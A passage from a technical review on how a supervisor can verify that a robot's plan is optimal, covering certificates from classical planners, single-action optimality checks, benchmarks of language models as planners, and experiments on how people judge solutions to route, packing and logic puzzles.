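To write this proof directly, the planner would have to know the true remaining cost of every state. Mugdan and colleagues show that the records of a finished search are enough. A blind search, which uses no heuristic, expands states in order of their cost from the start. Once it has found a plan of cost C*, it can give each state reached at cost g a lower bound of C* − g on its remaining cost. For example, it takes four actions to carry one parcel to C and drop it there, so the resulting state gets a bound of 6 − 4 = 2. This bound is below the true remaining cost, but it still rules out any plan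 through this state that costs less than 6.

A* leaves some states unexpanded because their cost so far plus their heuristic value is already at least C*. The certificate must then include a proof of each of these heuristic values. Mugdan and colleagues worked out such proofs for hmax, a heuristic that ignores deletions and sets the cost of achieving several facts to the highest cost of achieving any one of them. At the start of the two-parcel task, hmax is only 3, because it includes two moves to C and one drop but adds nothing for the pickups or the other drop.

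### How many plans the planners could certify

Mugdan and colleagues added both methods to the planner Fast Downward and tested them on competition benchmarks. Every action costs 1 in 1,190 of the tasks, and 637 tasks have other action costs. Each run had 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory, and the verifier had another four hours for each certificate.

| Method | Tasks | Plans found | Certificates produced | Certificates verified |
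|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, with hmax | 1,190 unit-cost | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| Budget, with merge-and-shrink | 1,190 unit-cost | 549 | 339 | 316 |
| Bounds for sets, blind search | 1,190 unit-cost | 413 | 372 | 364 |
| Bounds for sets, A* with hmax | 1,190 unit-cost | 448 | 380 | 324 |
| Bounds for sets, blind search | 637 other | 287 | 248 | 243 |
| Bounds for sets, A* with hmax | 637 other | 345 | 272 | 234 |

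Merge-and-shrink is a heuristic that computes costs in a simplified version of the state space. Time or memory limits caused all the losses from one column to the next, and the verifier found no false claim of optimality.

The budget method began with the most plans because it took them from A* with LM-cut. It also had a separate 30 minutes to produce each proof, but it failed at this stage on far more tasks than the other method did. With hmax, it was often at least 100 times slower than finding the plan alone. Deriving bounds for sets of states made the planner about 10 times slower on average.

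In total, A* with hmax found more plans than blind search (793 against 700) but produced fewer verified certificates (558 against 607). Certifying a plan found with hmax requires a separate proof of the heuristic value for every state that hmax saved the planner from expanding, and blind search needs no such proofs. This is a problem for certification because much of planners' speed comes from heuristics more complicated than hmax.

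### Proofs made of inequalities

Dold and colleagues found these certificates too closely tied to heuristics that reason forwards from the current state, as hmax does. They propose writing the proofs as pseudo-Boolean constraints instead. These are inequalities with whole-number coefficients over variables that are 0 or 1. For example, 2x + y + z ≥ 2 holds if x is 1 or if y and z both are. A proof derives new inequalities from old ones by adding them, multiplying them by whole numbers, or dividing them and rounding up.

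Rounding up makes these proofs surprisingly powerful. Take the earlier blocks-world deadlocks {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, for which counting separate deadlocks gave a bound one move too low. Let a be 1 if the robot sets block A aside and 0 if it doesn't, and define b and c in the same way. Breaking all three deadlocks requires

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. These three lines close the gap, and a person can check them as easily as a computer can.

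To certify that no plan costs less than B, Dold and colleagues use a property of a state and the cost of reaching it. The certificate describes the property and proves three things about it:

- It holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards.
- It does not hold for any goal state reached at a cost below B.

The property therefore holds throughout any plan, so no plan can reach the goal at a cost below B. For the lights, a suitable property is the single inequality "the number of lights on is at most the number of actions used". Each action adds 1 to the number of actions and at most 1 to the number of lights on, so the inequality continues to hold. When all n lights are on, at least n actions must have been used.

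The parcel problem has a similar proof, based on the earlier count of pickups, drops and moves still needed. The number of actions used so far plus this count is always at least 6. The total starts at 0 + 6, and no action lowers it, because each action adds 1 to the number used and reduces the count by at most 1. At the goal the count is 0, so the robot must have used at least 6 actions.

A* builds such a property from its records as it runs, rather than searching for a compact one. Whenever it expands a state that it reached at cost g, it logs an inequality that represents being in that state at a cost of g or more. For states it leaves unexpanded, the heuristic supplies a property showing that the goal is too far away to reach for less than B. The property for the whole search is that at least one of these inequalities or heuristic properties holds. B isn't available until the planner has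 found the plan, so the log uses placeholders for costs, which the planner defines at the end.

The size of the log depends on the heuristic. To build a pattern database, the planner keeps only some of the facts, solves the simplified task in advance from every state and stores the costs in a table. One property covers the whole table, so each state that the planner looks up needs only a short additional proof. With hmax, the planner has to log a new property for every state it evaluates. For the 20 lights, hmax is 1 until all the lights are on, so A* has to expand at least 1,048,555 states and describe each one in the certificate, even though one inequality would be enough to prove optimality.

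Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows down A* with these heuristics by at most a constant factor, but they do not measure that factor experimentally. Measurements from other optimisation problems vary widely. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems in which logging could make solving more than 10 times slower and checking could take about 1,000 times as long as solving. In the study that caught Gurobi's errors, logging increased the tested solver's running time by a median of 10.7 percent, and checking the proof took a median of almost six times as long as solving.

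*A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) relates these certificates to ones that show a circuit design can never enter an unsafe state. A hardware certificate contains a suitable property but no proofs, so the checker has to find the proofs itself. This makes checking coNP-complete, as it would be for planning certificates without their proofs. In the worst case, a supervisor who is told the right property but not why it holds faces a problem in the same class as verifying the plan unaided. In practice, checkers usually perform well. At a 2024 hardware competition, checking mostly took a fraction of the solving time and exposed 21 invalid certificates.

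Helmert and Schindler also ask whether additional features of the hardware certificates could help with planning techniques that nobody has yet certified efficiently. One is partial-order reduction, which saves work by not trying the same independent actions in every order.

### What the supervisor still has to trust

The supervisor will see the verifier's one-word verdict but will almost never read the certificate itself. Mugdan and colleagues plot the sizes of their certificates on a scale from about a kilobyte to about 100 gigabytes, and ten megabytes of text would fill several thousand pages. Better engineering can shorten many certificates, but probably not all, because short certificates for every optimal plan would imply NP = coNP.

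That verdict is still worth more than the planner's own claim, because the verifier is smaller, changes less often and works with many planners. People can also examine it much more thoroughly. Dold and colleagues use a checker called VeriPB, which now has a formally verified backend, CakePB, according to *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026). In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that a valid certificate of this kind rules out cheaper plans. Language models wrote the formal proofs under Traytel's direction. In *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, Nicodemus (2026) did related work on certificates for unsolvable tasks.

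An optimality certificate doesn't help if the task description is wrong. *PBLean* (2026), a paper on checking VeriPB proofs in the proof assistant Lean, points out that a certificate "says nothing about whether those constraints correctly model the intended problem". *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the 2023 planning competition. One training task in a domain about robots painting floor tiles listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so another robot could move onto the same tile. A planner could have produced a valid optimality certificate for this task, and the plan might still have been impossible on a real floor.

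Pereira and colleagues found the error because their planner checks its assumptions about a task before it starts. A supervisor's time may be better spent reading a list of such assumptions than reading any part of the certificate. For example, a person who knows the building can confirm that no two robots stand on the same tile, which the verifier can't do.

### Steps that every plan must contain

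The lower-bound arguments that people can follow mostly involve counting necessary steps. A simple test can often show that an action is necessary. The test removes the action from the task, ignores all deletions, and keeps applying whatever actions are possible until no new facts become true. If a goal fact is still missing, every plan must contain the removed action, because in a STRIPS task deletions can only make the goal harder to reach.

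Without "drop parcel 1 in C", for instance, "parcel 1 in C" never becomes true. Without "move from B to C", the robot never gets to C and can't drop anything there. Each of the six actions in the plan is necessary in this way, so every valid plan must contain all six and none can be shorter. The supervisor can confirm this by checking six short claims, or 22 if there are ten parcels.

The test is less useful when a plan has to repeat an action. For the one-handed robot, which needs ten actions, it finds only the same six. Because the test ignores deletions, "hand free" remains true after a pickup, as if the robot could carry both parcels. A person can supply the missing step by noting that a single hand holds one parcel, so the robot has to go to C twice and return once. That makes six moves, two pickups and two drops. This argument is just as short, but it depends on the number of trips,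 which doesn't appear in the task description.

For each of 13 domains, Pereira and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a heuristic and a proof that the heuristic is admissible, at an average cost of $17.30. Lean checks each proof once, and the proof then covers every task in the domain that satisfies the listed assumptions. The planner rejected only 3 of 1,170 test tasks for violating them. It solved 348, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. A general theorem about the planner's search guarantees that the plans it returns are optimal, so it doesn't produce a certificate for each one. The supervisor still has to trust Lean and the program that reads in the task.

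Many of these heuristics count actions in a way that a person can follow. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate and picks up spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. If four nuts are loose, the worker is carrying one spanner and the gate is six steps away, the remaining plan needs at least four tightenings, three pickups and six steps, for a total of 13. If only two usable spanners are left on the path, the task is impossible. The planner solved 72 of the 90 Spanner tasks, while Scorpion solved 30, and Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the test for missing spanners.

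In Miconic, a lift carries passengers between floors and can go from any floor to any other in one move. The heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, who has to board and leave, and one for each passenger already aboard. It adds one move for each floor, except the current one, where someone has to board or leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, and three passengers want to travel from 2 to 5, from 2 to 7 and from 5 to 2. Boarding and leaving take six actions, and visiting floors 2, 5 and 7 takes at least three moves, so the lower bound is nine.

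The shortest plan takes ten actions. As with the truck in Logistics, two trips in opposite directions force a second visit, here to floor 2 or floor 5. Giving the supervisor this reason as well completes the proof. The heuristic doesn't account for it, so the planner has to search to rule out a nine-action plan.

Short counts are harder to find when objects get in each other's way. In Sokoban, a robot pushes boxes to marked squares. The heuristic adds up the fewest pushes each box would need if the other boxes weren't there, then adds the robot's walk to its first push. It also calculates, for each box, how many moves and pushes the robot would need to deliver that box alone. The two results may include some of the same actions, so the heuristic uses the larger one instead of adding them. A supervisor can understand the idea, but few people would want to check the tables of distances that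 the numbers come from. The numbers also leave out every detour that the boxes force on one another.

When the count for the initial state equals the plan's cost, a planner could show the supervisor the count and leave out the search. When the count is lower, it is still a partial explanation. In the lift example, where the plan has ten actions, the count shows that at least nine are needed, and the supervisor has to rely on the program only for the claim that nine are not enough.

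## A learned planner checked one decision at a time

Certificates and lower bounds mostly come from programs that search, and many newer planners do not search. A neural action policy is a trained network that takes the current state and outputs one action. The robot executes the action, feeds in the next state and gets another action. A language model can write a whole plan as text. Either may work well, but nothing guarantees that a proposed action is the best available, or even that it leads towards the goal.

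### One action in one state

Eisenhut and colleagues define an action optimality check for single decisions of this kind. The check takes a state from which the robot can still reach the goal and an action it can execute there. The action is optimal if at least one optimal plan from that state begins with it. This means that the action's cost plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal afterwards must equal the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the original state.

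In the two-parcel task, picking up either parcel 1 or parcel 2 is an optimal first action. Walking to B empty-handed is not optimal, because the robot would then still need seven actions, for a total of eight instead of six.

Applying the check to every step shows where a poor plan goes wrong. The results for the plan that carries the parcels one at a time are below.

| Step | Fewest actions left before | Fewest actions left after | Actions wasted |
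|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up parcel 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Move from B to C | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Drop parcel 1 in C | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| The other six steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The long walk back to A is the best thing the robot can do by that point, even though it looks wasteful. The robot made its mistakes earlier, when it left A with only one parcel and when it went on from B instead of turning back. The extra actions that such mistakes add always sum to the plan's total excess, here 10 − 6 = 4. A valid plan is therefore optimal exactly when every action passes the check.

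Passing a single check doesn't show that the whole plan is optimal, because picking up parcel 1 is the first step of both the 6-action plan and the 10-action plan. If some actions are free, a policy can even pass every check and never reach the goal. Suppose moving costs nothing and the robot, holding both parcels, moves back and forth between A and B forever. Each move leaves the remaining cost unchanged, so each is optimal by the definition.

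### Why asking about one step is no easier

Checking a single action this way is PSPACE-complete. To prove this, Eisenhut and colleagues take an arbitrary planning task and add a new state before it, where the robot has two options. It can enter the original task at no cost, or take a shortcut to the goal, like the one described earlier, that costs more than the original task's cheapest plan possibly could. The shortcut guarantees that the goal is reachable from the new state. Entering the original task is optimal if that task has a plan, and otherwise leads to a dead end. A fast check for single actions would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether a planning task has a plan.

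To show that the check needs only polynomial memory, they describe a program that raises a budget in small steps. At each step, it determines whether any plan within the budget begins with the tested action, and whether any begins with a different one. It stops at the first budget that allows either kind of plan. The tested action is optimal if a plan within that budget begins with it.

The hardness result still holds if every action costs 1. We could replace the high-cost shortcut with a binary counter that has one more bit than the original task has facts, and counting to the end would take longer than any plan the original task could need. When every action costs 1, verifying a whole written plan is only coNP-complete, because the plan's length limits the length of any refutation. A question about one step has no written plan to set that limit. In the worst case, checking only the robot's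 next move is therefore at least as hard for a supervisor as checking the entire plan.

### A single search with tags

The obvious check runs A* twice, from the current state and from the state after the tested action, and compares the two optimal costs. The searches don't always have to finish. For example, if the supervisor already has a six-action plan and the second search shows that every plan through the tested action takes at least eight actions, the tested action is not optimal.

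Eisenhut and colleagues found a better method that needs only one A* search. The search tags every state whose cheapest known path begins with the tested action. New states inherit the tag from the state they came from. If two equally cheap paths lead to the same state and only one begins with the tested action, the state gets the tag. Among waiting states with the same total of cost so far and heuristic value, the search picks tagged ones first. As a result, the first goal state the search selects is tagged exactly when some optimal plan begins with the tested action.

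The search can often stop well before it reaches a goal. If every waiting state has a tag, all remaining possibilities begin with the tested action, so the action is optimal. If none of them has a tag, the action is not optimal.

Suppose the robot again moves empty-handed to B, and the search uses the counting heuristic from the parcel example. The initial state and the state after the move both have a total of 6, so the search continues from the tagged one, in B. Going back to A reaches the initial state by a longer path, so the search discards it. Going on to C also gives a total of 6, but from C the robot can only return to B, again by a longer path. No tagged state is then waiting, so the search rejects the move. It has examined two states without finding a plan or determining the cost of one.

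Confirming that "pick up parcel 1" is optimal takes more steps because the search has to follow tagged states all the way to the goal. But the total for these states stays at 6, so the search never goes back to try a different first action.

### Results on competition tasks

Eisenhut and colleagues used 1,589 tasks from planning competitions between 1998 and 2023. For each task, they picked two random actions possible in the initial state, which gave 3,178 decisions to check. Each check had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. The table compares the single search with two plain A* searches run one after the other.

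| Heuristic | Decided by two searches | Decided by the single search | Undecided by the single search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-cut | 1,507 | 1,640 | 1,538 |
| Cartesian abstraction | 1,559 | 1,648 | 1,530 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 1,541 | 1,616 | 1,562 |

Cartesian abstraction, like merge-and-shrink, computes costs in a simplified version of the state space.

The single search was better with every heuristic, but about half the decisions remained undecided. Eisenhut and colleagues also ran the two searches in parallel with LAMA, a planner that quickly finds a valid plan and then tries to improve it, to give the searches a plan to compare against. This took three times as much time and memory but decided more cases than the single search only with the merge-and-shrink heuristic (1,622 against 1,616).

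Early stopping made some checks much faster than planning. With LM-cut, the single search settled 106 decisions in less than a tenth of a second each in cases where ordinary A* took at least a minute to find an optimal plan or failed to find one. So a supervisor can sometimes get a firm answer about one step of a task that is too hard to solve optimally, though nobody can tell in advance which steps these are.

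Eisenhut and colleagues also tried tests that need no search once a planner has computed a dominance function, which gives a guaranteed minimum for how much better one state is than another. If the state after an action is better than the state before it by at least the action's cost, the action is optimal. These tests decided only 314 cases, but about 70 of those were cases the single search had missed. The planner computes the function only once per task, so it could be worth computing when there are many decisions to check.

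One intended use is testing learned policies. Existing test programs look for states from which a policy takes a suboptimal route. If the policy still reaches the goal from such a state, at least one of its decisions must have been wrong, and the check can find which. Engineers could also check a sample of decisions on small tasks, where the search is likely to finish. A sample with no errors is limited evidence, though, because a policy that chooses badly in 1 percent of states would still pass 100 independent random checks about 37 percent of the time.

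With LM-cut, 830 of the 1,640 random actions decided in the experiment were optimal. A policy whose first moves passed the check half the time on these tasks would therefore do about as well as random choice.

### Valid plans from language models

Most tests of language models as planners measure only validity, usually by running the model's plan through VAL.

Progress by this measure has been fast. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight competition domains. They gave each language model one attempt per task, without tools, and gave the classical planners 30 minutes per task.

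| Planner | Valid plans (of 360) | With all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won the 2023 competition's track for planners that may return any valid plan. Random names don't affect classical planners, but they remove hints such as the everyday meaning of "unstack". Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse without these hints. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised familiar domains from their structure, but the drop was also small in the four domains it never recognised.

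The results vary a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but on the 45 Rovers tasks Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The set-up around the model can also matter. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four task sets from *PlanBench*, an older collection of planning tasks. Gemini 3 Flash alone had an average success rate of about 97 percent. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it reached 100 percent on three of the four sets when used in a pipeline built around PDDL, the standard input language for planners.

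These scores don't measure whether the plans were optimal. Corrêa and colleagues found that in the blocks world, Gemini's reasoning often follows the simple method of putting all the blocks on the table first. A plan made this way can be nearly twice as long as necessary and still count as a success.

### Optimal plans from language models

To measure optimality, researchers need tasks whose optimal cost they know. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) designed blocks-world tasks whose optimal cost can be calculated with a formula, and tested Gemini 3 Pro on them.

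In the smallest task that varies everything at once, the robot has to put block b3 on block b16. There are seven blocks on top of b3 and three on top of b16. Lifting a block and setting it down are separate actions, so clearing the ten blocks takes at least 20 actions, and moving b3 takes two more. Any valid plan therefore needs at least 22 actions, and Gemini's plan had exactly 22. A supervisor who validates the plan and follows this count has confirmed that it is optimal, regardless of what produced it.

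The full results for the four sets of tasks are below.

| Task set | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything grows at once | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Taller towers, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| More towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

Across all four sets, Gemini produced valid plans for 61 tasks, about a third of the total. Of these plans, 43 were optimal, including one with 766 actions. LAMA solved fewer tasks than Gemini in the first three sets, and A* with LM-cut solved almost none in any of them. But both had only 60 seconds, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an optimal planner can do in the usual half hour.

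The tasks in the first three sets are also unusually easy to plan optimally, because no goal block gets in the way of another and the robot can clear one tower after the next. When each tower has two goal blocks, the robot can save actions by putting a goal block straight onto the new tower as soon as it is free, instead of setting it down on the table first. Gemini's plans mostly didn't do this. In that set, 13 of its valid plans were between 20 and 46 percent longer than optimal. For eight towers, its plan used 110 actions, while LAMA found an optimal plan with 84.

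Bohnet and colleagues also found that Gemini's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 tokens (word fragments) per action. They take this as evidence that the model simulates a procedure step by step. If so, any optimal plans it produces are optimal because the procedure happens to suit the task, not because the model has ruled out shorter ones. A summary of its reasoning on the b3 task includes a step to make sure that "the plan is optimized", but no real argument that it is.

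A plan's length can't show that it is optimal until the plan has passed validation. Several of Gemini's invalid plans for tall towers had the optimal number of actions. Others were shorter than the minimum, so the lower bound alone is enough to reject them.

Older models also failed mainly by writing invalid plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of both on 50 small tasks, and used breadth-first search to calculate the optimal plan lengths. The best combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. Of the valid plans the models wrote in one go, 83 percent had the optimal length. That figure probably overstates their ability to find optimal plans, because the tasks that a weak model can solve tend to offer few opportunities for unnecessary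 steps.

The other ten tasks had no plan, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. A plan is optimal only if the task can't be solved in fewer steps, so a model that almost never concludes that a task is impossible is unreliable for checking whether its own plan could be shorter. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

When actions have different costs, a model can reliably complete a task and still overpay. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that plan parts of a trip by calling tools. An agent can pay for each step separately or buy bundles of consecutive steps, which may cost slightly more or less than their parts. If no single bundle covers the whole task, a five-step task can be divided in at most 15 ways, so a person could find the cheapest by comparing 15 totals. GPT-4o completed 90.3 percent of these tasks but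 chose the cheapest sequence in only 13.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 93.6 percent and chose the cheapest in 59.8 percent. GPT-5 chose the cheapest in 95.5 percent, but in fewer than 75 percent of the hardest tasks with fixed prices, and in about 35 percent when prices changed along the way.

*DetourBench* (2026) compares the number of actions agents take with the exact minimum, in tasks where they have to look up records before they can act. A program with access to every record finds the smallest total number of lookups and other actions by exhaustive search. The five models succeeded in 58.7 to 96.0 percent of their attempts. In successful attempts, the minimum was on average 80 to 89 percent of the number of actions used, and the most successful models were not always the closest to the minimum.

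Each agent could use only about one and a half times the minimum number of actions, so very wasteful attempts count as failures and the percentage can't fall much below 67. The minimum is also based on knowledge that the agent lacks. If two records look alike and the agent opens the wrong one first, that counts as a detour, even though the agent couldn't have known which one was right.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, no method that relies on a language model alone to generate plans guarantees that they are optimal, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. A language model can still help guarantee optimality if it writes something another program can check, such as the admissibility proofs in Pereira and colleagues' work. So far, their planner handles only tasks in which every action costs 1, and its proofs do not cover cases where it reports that no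 plan exists.

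## People solving route, packing and logic puzzles

A supervisor who receives a plan without a certificate has to judge it unaided. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from puzzles whose computational difficulty is known, such as finding a short route, packing a bag or satisfying a logical formula.

The experiments involve three abilities that are easy to confuse. People may produce a good solution without knowing how good it is. They may recognise an optimal solution, perhaps by its shape. They may also be justified in saying that nothing better exists, which requires a reason that rules out every alternative, such as the count of pickups, drops and moves for the parcels.

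### Drawing tours

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. It is NP-hard, and the number of possible tours grows very fast, from 181,440 for 10 points to about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20.

*Global perceptual processing in problem solving* (Ormerod and Chronicle, 1999) describes an experiment that Ormerod and James MacGregor published in 1996. People drew tours through 10 or 20 points, and the paper reports that even the worst tours were less than 1 percent longer than the estimated optimum. The best tours from three simple computer methods were on average between 2.1 and 7.3 percent too long.

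These results are unusually good. *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours* (MacGregor, 2017) reports that human tours are typically 0 to 25 percent longer than the optimum. The choice of points may explain some of the difference. For the 10-point puzzles, the researchers started with points around a circle and moved between one and five of them inside. A shortest tour never crosses itself, so it has to visit the points on the outer boundary in order, and the person only needs to decide where to fit in the inner points. Only 9 tours visit the boundary points in order when there is one inner point, and 15,120 do when there are five, which is still only a twelfth of all possible tours. The participants' tours also differed more from one another as the number of inner points rose.

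### Packing knapsacks

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) had 20 people try eight such puzzles twice each, with four minutes per attempt and a computer adding up the values and weights. The puzzles had 10 or 12 items, according to *Not so smart?*, a 2023 drug study that reused them.

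The participants found the optimal set in 37.4 percent of their attempts, with success rates ranging from about 3 percent on the hardest puzzle to 74 percent on the easiest. Even so, their sets were worth 97.4 percent of the optimum on average, compared with 85.3 percent for filling the knapsack at random.

To see what makes one of these puzzles hard, suppose a knapsack holds 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth $7. A greedy method always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. It takes A, has no room for B or C and ends with $9, although B and C together are worth $14. If someone puts B in first, the greedy method adds C and reaches the optimum. Murawski and Bossaerts measured a puzzle's difficulty by the smallest number of items that a person has to pick by trial and error before the greedy method can complete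 the best set. That number is 1 in this example. Fewer participants found the optimum in puzzles where the number was higher.

The value of a set of items was a poor guide to whether it was optimal. The average value, as a share of the optimum, was highest on the puzzles that the fewest people solved, with a correlation of 0.84 across the eight puzzles. Someone who reaches 99 percent of the best possible value may still have chosen several wrong items.

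### Judging a finished solution

Murawski and Bossaerts also looked for signs that people knew when they had found the optimum. Of the participants who found it on their first attempt at a puzzle, 31.2 percent missed it on the second. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that people mostly did not know they had succeeded. The evidence is indirect, because someone might have recognised the best set and then forgotten which items were in it. Payment also depended on value, so a near miss reduced it very little. Asking people how sure they were would have been more direct.

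Ormerod and Chronicle showed people finished tours through 10 points and asked whether each was the shortest possible. Each tour was either optimal or roughly 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent longer. In one version, 22 people had two seconds for each of 210 tours. They were almost always right about the optimal tours and those that were 45 percent longer. On tours that were 15 percent longer, they did no better than chance.

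The near-perfect score on optimal tours is therefore less impressive than it sounds. If half the tours shown were optimal and the other half were 15 percent too long, people would accept nearly all of the optimal tours and about half of the longer ones, so only about two in three of the tours they accepted would be optimal.

In an earlier version without a time limit, 14 people also made many mistakes on tours that were 15 to 35 percent too long, though they typically spent only a few seconds on each. This version included tours that looked much like the optimum but were on average 2.6 percent longer, and the researchers counted "yes" as the correct answer for them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people can distinguish an optimal tour from a very good one, which a supervisor needs to do when a robot has a competent planner.

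Ormerod and Chronicle think that people quickly form an impression of the best overall shape and compare the tour with it. Another group of 24 people rated how good the tours looked as figures and gave the shorter tours better ratings. But MacGregor reports that when Douglas Vickers and colleagues had people rate 162 tours through 25 points, the results differed too much between individuals to generalise easily.

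MacGregor's own experiments show that such impressions can mislead. Twenty people saw pairs of tours through the same points and had ten seconds to say which was shorter. The lengths differed by less than 2 percent. When only one of the tours crossed itself, people judged it longer 66 percent of the time, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. They also tended to think that the tour enclosing a smaller area was shorter, as did 20 new participants in a later experiment.

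A tour that crosses itself isn't optimal, because uncrossing the two lines always gives a shorter tour. But it can still be shorter than another tour that has no crossings, and the absence of crossings doesn't prove that a tour is optimal. Checking for crossings would also miss most mistakes, because human tours rarely have them. In results from several studies that MacGregor cites, only 6 percent of 1,826 tours had a crossing.

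### When the right answer is "no"

To confirm that a plan is optimal, the supervisor has to answer "no" when asked whether a better one exists. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) studied yes-or-no questions of this kind. They asked 23 people whether a tour within a given length existed, and 24 people whether some assignment satisfied a 3-SAT formula. About half the correct answers were "yes". They compared the responses with those from their earlier study of knapsack problems.

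| Puzzle | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Accuracy on "yes" and "no" puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | no clear difference |
| 3-SAT formula | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | lower on "yes" |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | no clear difference |

People spent less time on "yes" puzzles with tours and formulas, as one would expect, since they can stop as soon as they find a solution. But they were not clearly more accurate on "yes" puzzles of any of the three kinds. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) also found no difference in accuracy between "yes" and "no" questions. Their 20 participants each answered 56 knapsack questions in a brain scanner and got 78 percent right. The researchers had expected no difference because in theory the two answers differ in how hard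 a proof is to check, and the participants only had to give an answer.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that people can justify a "no". Someone who answers "no" whenever a search finds nothing will be right on every "no" puzzle, however poor the search, but wrong on any "yes" puzzle where the search misses a solution. That may be why people did worse on formulas that could be satisfied.

A person could in principle prove that a formula with five variables can't be satisfied, because there are only 32 assignments and each clause rules out four of them. Nobody can check every tour of 20 cities this way, so someone who correctly says that no shorter tour exists must be relying on something else.

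Franco and colleagues suggest that people rule out whole groups of candidates by reasoning. Their evidence is that accuracy on "no" puzzles depended on how far the limit was from the true optimum, even though these puzzles had no solution to find. For tours, a simpler explanation is that a person whose best tour is 20 percent over the limit will probably answer "no" with more confidence than one whose best tour is 1 percent over. This is a sensible way to answer, but it assumes that the person's best tour is close to optimal.

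In all three puzzles, people made the most mistakes where random puzzles are about as likely to have a solution as not. For formulas with five variables, this is at around 24 clauses. A random formula with 10 clauses has an average of 8.4 satisfying assignments, so one is easy to find. With 24 clauses the average is 1.3, and with 35 it is 0.3, so there are many contradictions. Near the point where people made the most mistakes, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times lower for tours, five times lower for formulas and four times lower for knapsacks.

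The distance between the limit and the true optimum was an even better predictor for tours, explaining 74 percent of the variation in accuracy between puzzles, compared with 47 percent for knapsacks and 17 percent for formulas. This makes optimality verification harder, because the limit is always just below the optimum. If the shortest plan has 12 actions, it may be fairly easy to see that 6 are not enough, but the supervisor has to rule out 11. An average accuracy of 85 percent over a mixture of easy and hard limits therefore probably overstates how well people would verify optimality.

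### Reasons that nothing better exists

Carruthers, Stege and Masson (2018), in *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems*, question whether people asked for an optimal solution are really trying to find one. They argue that people can't aim at a goal if they can't tell when they have reached it. One of their examples is vertex cover, which is like placing as few guards as possible at the junctions of a building's corridors so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. To confirm that six guards are the minimum, a person would have to rule out every placement of five, and comparing even a small number of placements exceeds working memory.

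They propose also testing people with a stated target, such as "find a placement with at most six guards, or say that none exists". People can then tell when they have found a solution, but if none exists, confirming that is as hard as before.

Carruthers and colleagues say there may be other ways to confirm an optimum, but that it isn't clear what these would be. Some puzzles have simple ones. If six of the corridors have no junctions in common, each needs its own guard, so a solution with six guards is optimal. The argument is weaker when corridors share junctions, as it was for overlapping deadlocks in the blocks world.

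If we could cut items A, B and C into pieces, the most valuable way to fill the knapsack would be with all of A and four fifths of B, worth $9 + $5.60 = $14.60. Whole items can't beat this, and every item's value is a whole number of dollars, so no set that fits is worth more than $14. B and C together are worth $14, so they are optimal.

A similar bound exists for tours. A tour connects each point to two others, so its length is at least half the sum of every point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For the corners of a square with sides of 1 metre, the bound is 4 metres, the length of the tour around the edge. The bound can also be far too low. If six points form two triangles with sides of 1 metre, at least 10 metres apart, the bound is only 6 metres because it leaves out the trip from one triangle to the other and back. Every tour of these points is at least 24 metres long.

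In the experiments on tours, knapsacks and formulas, participants submitted solutions or pressed a key for "yes" or "no", without having to give reasons. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well people could justify a claim of optimality if someone taught them how.

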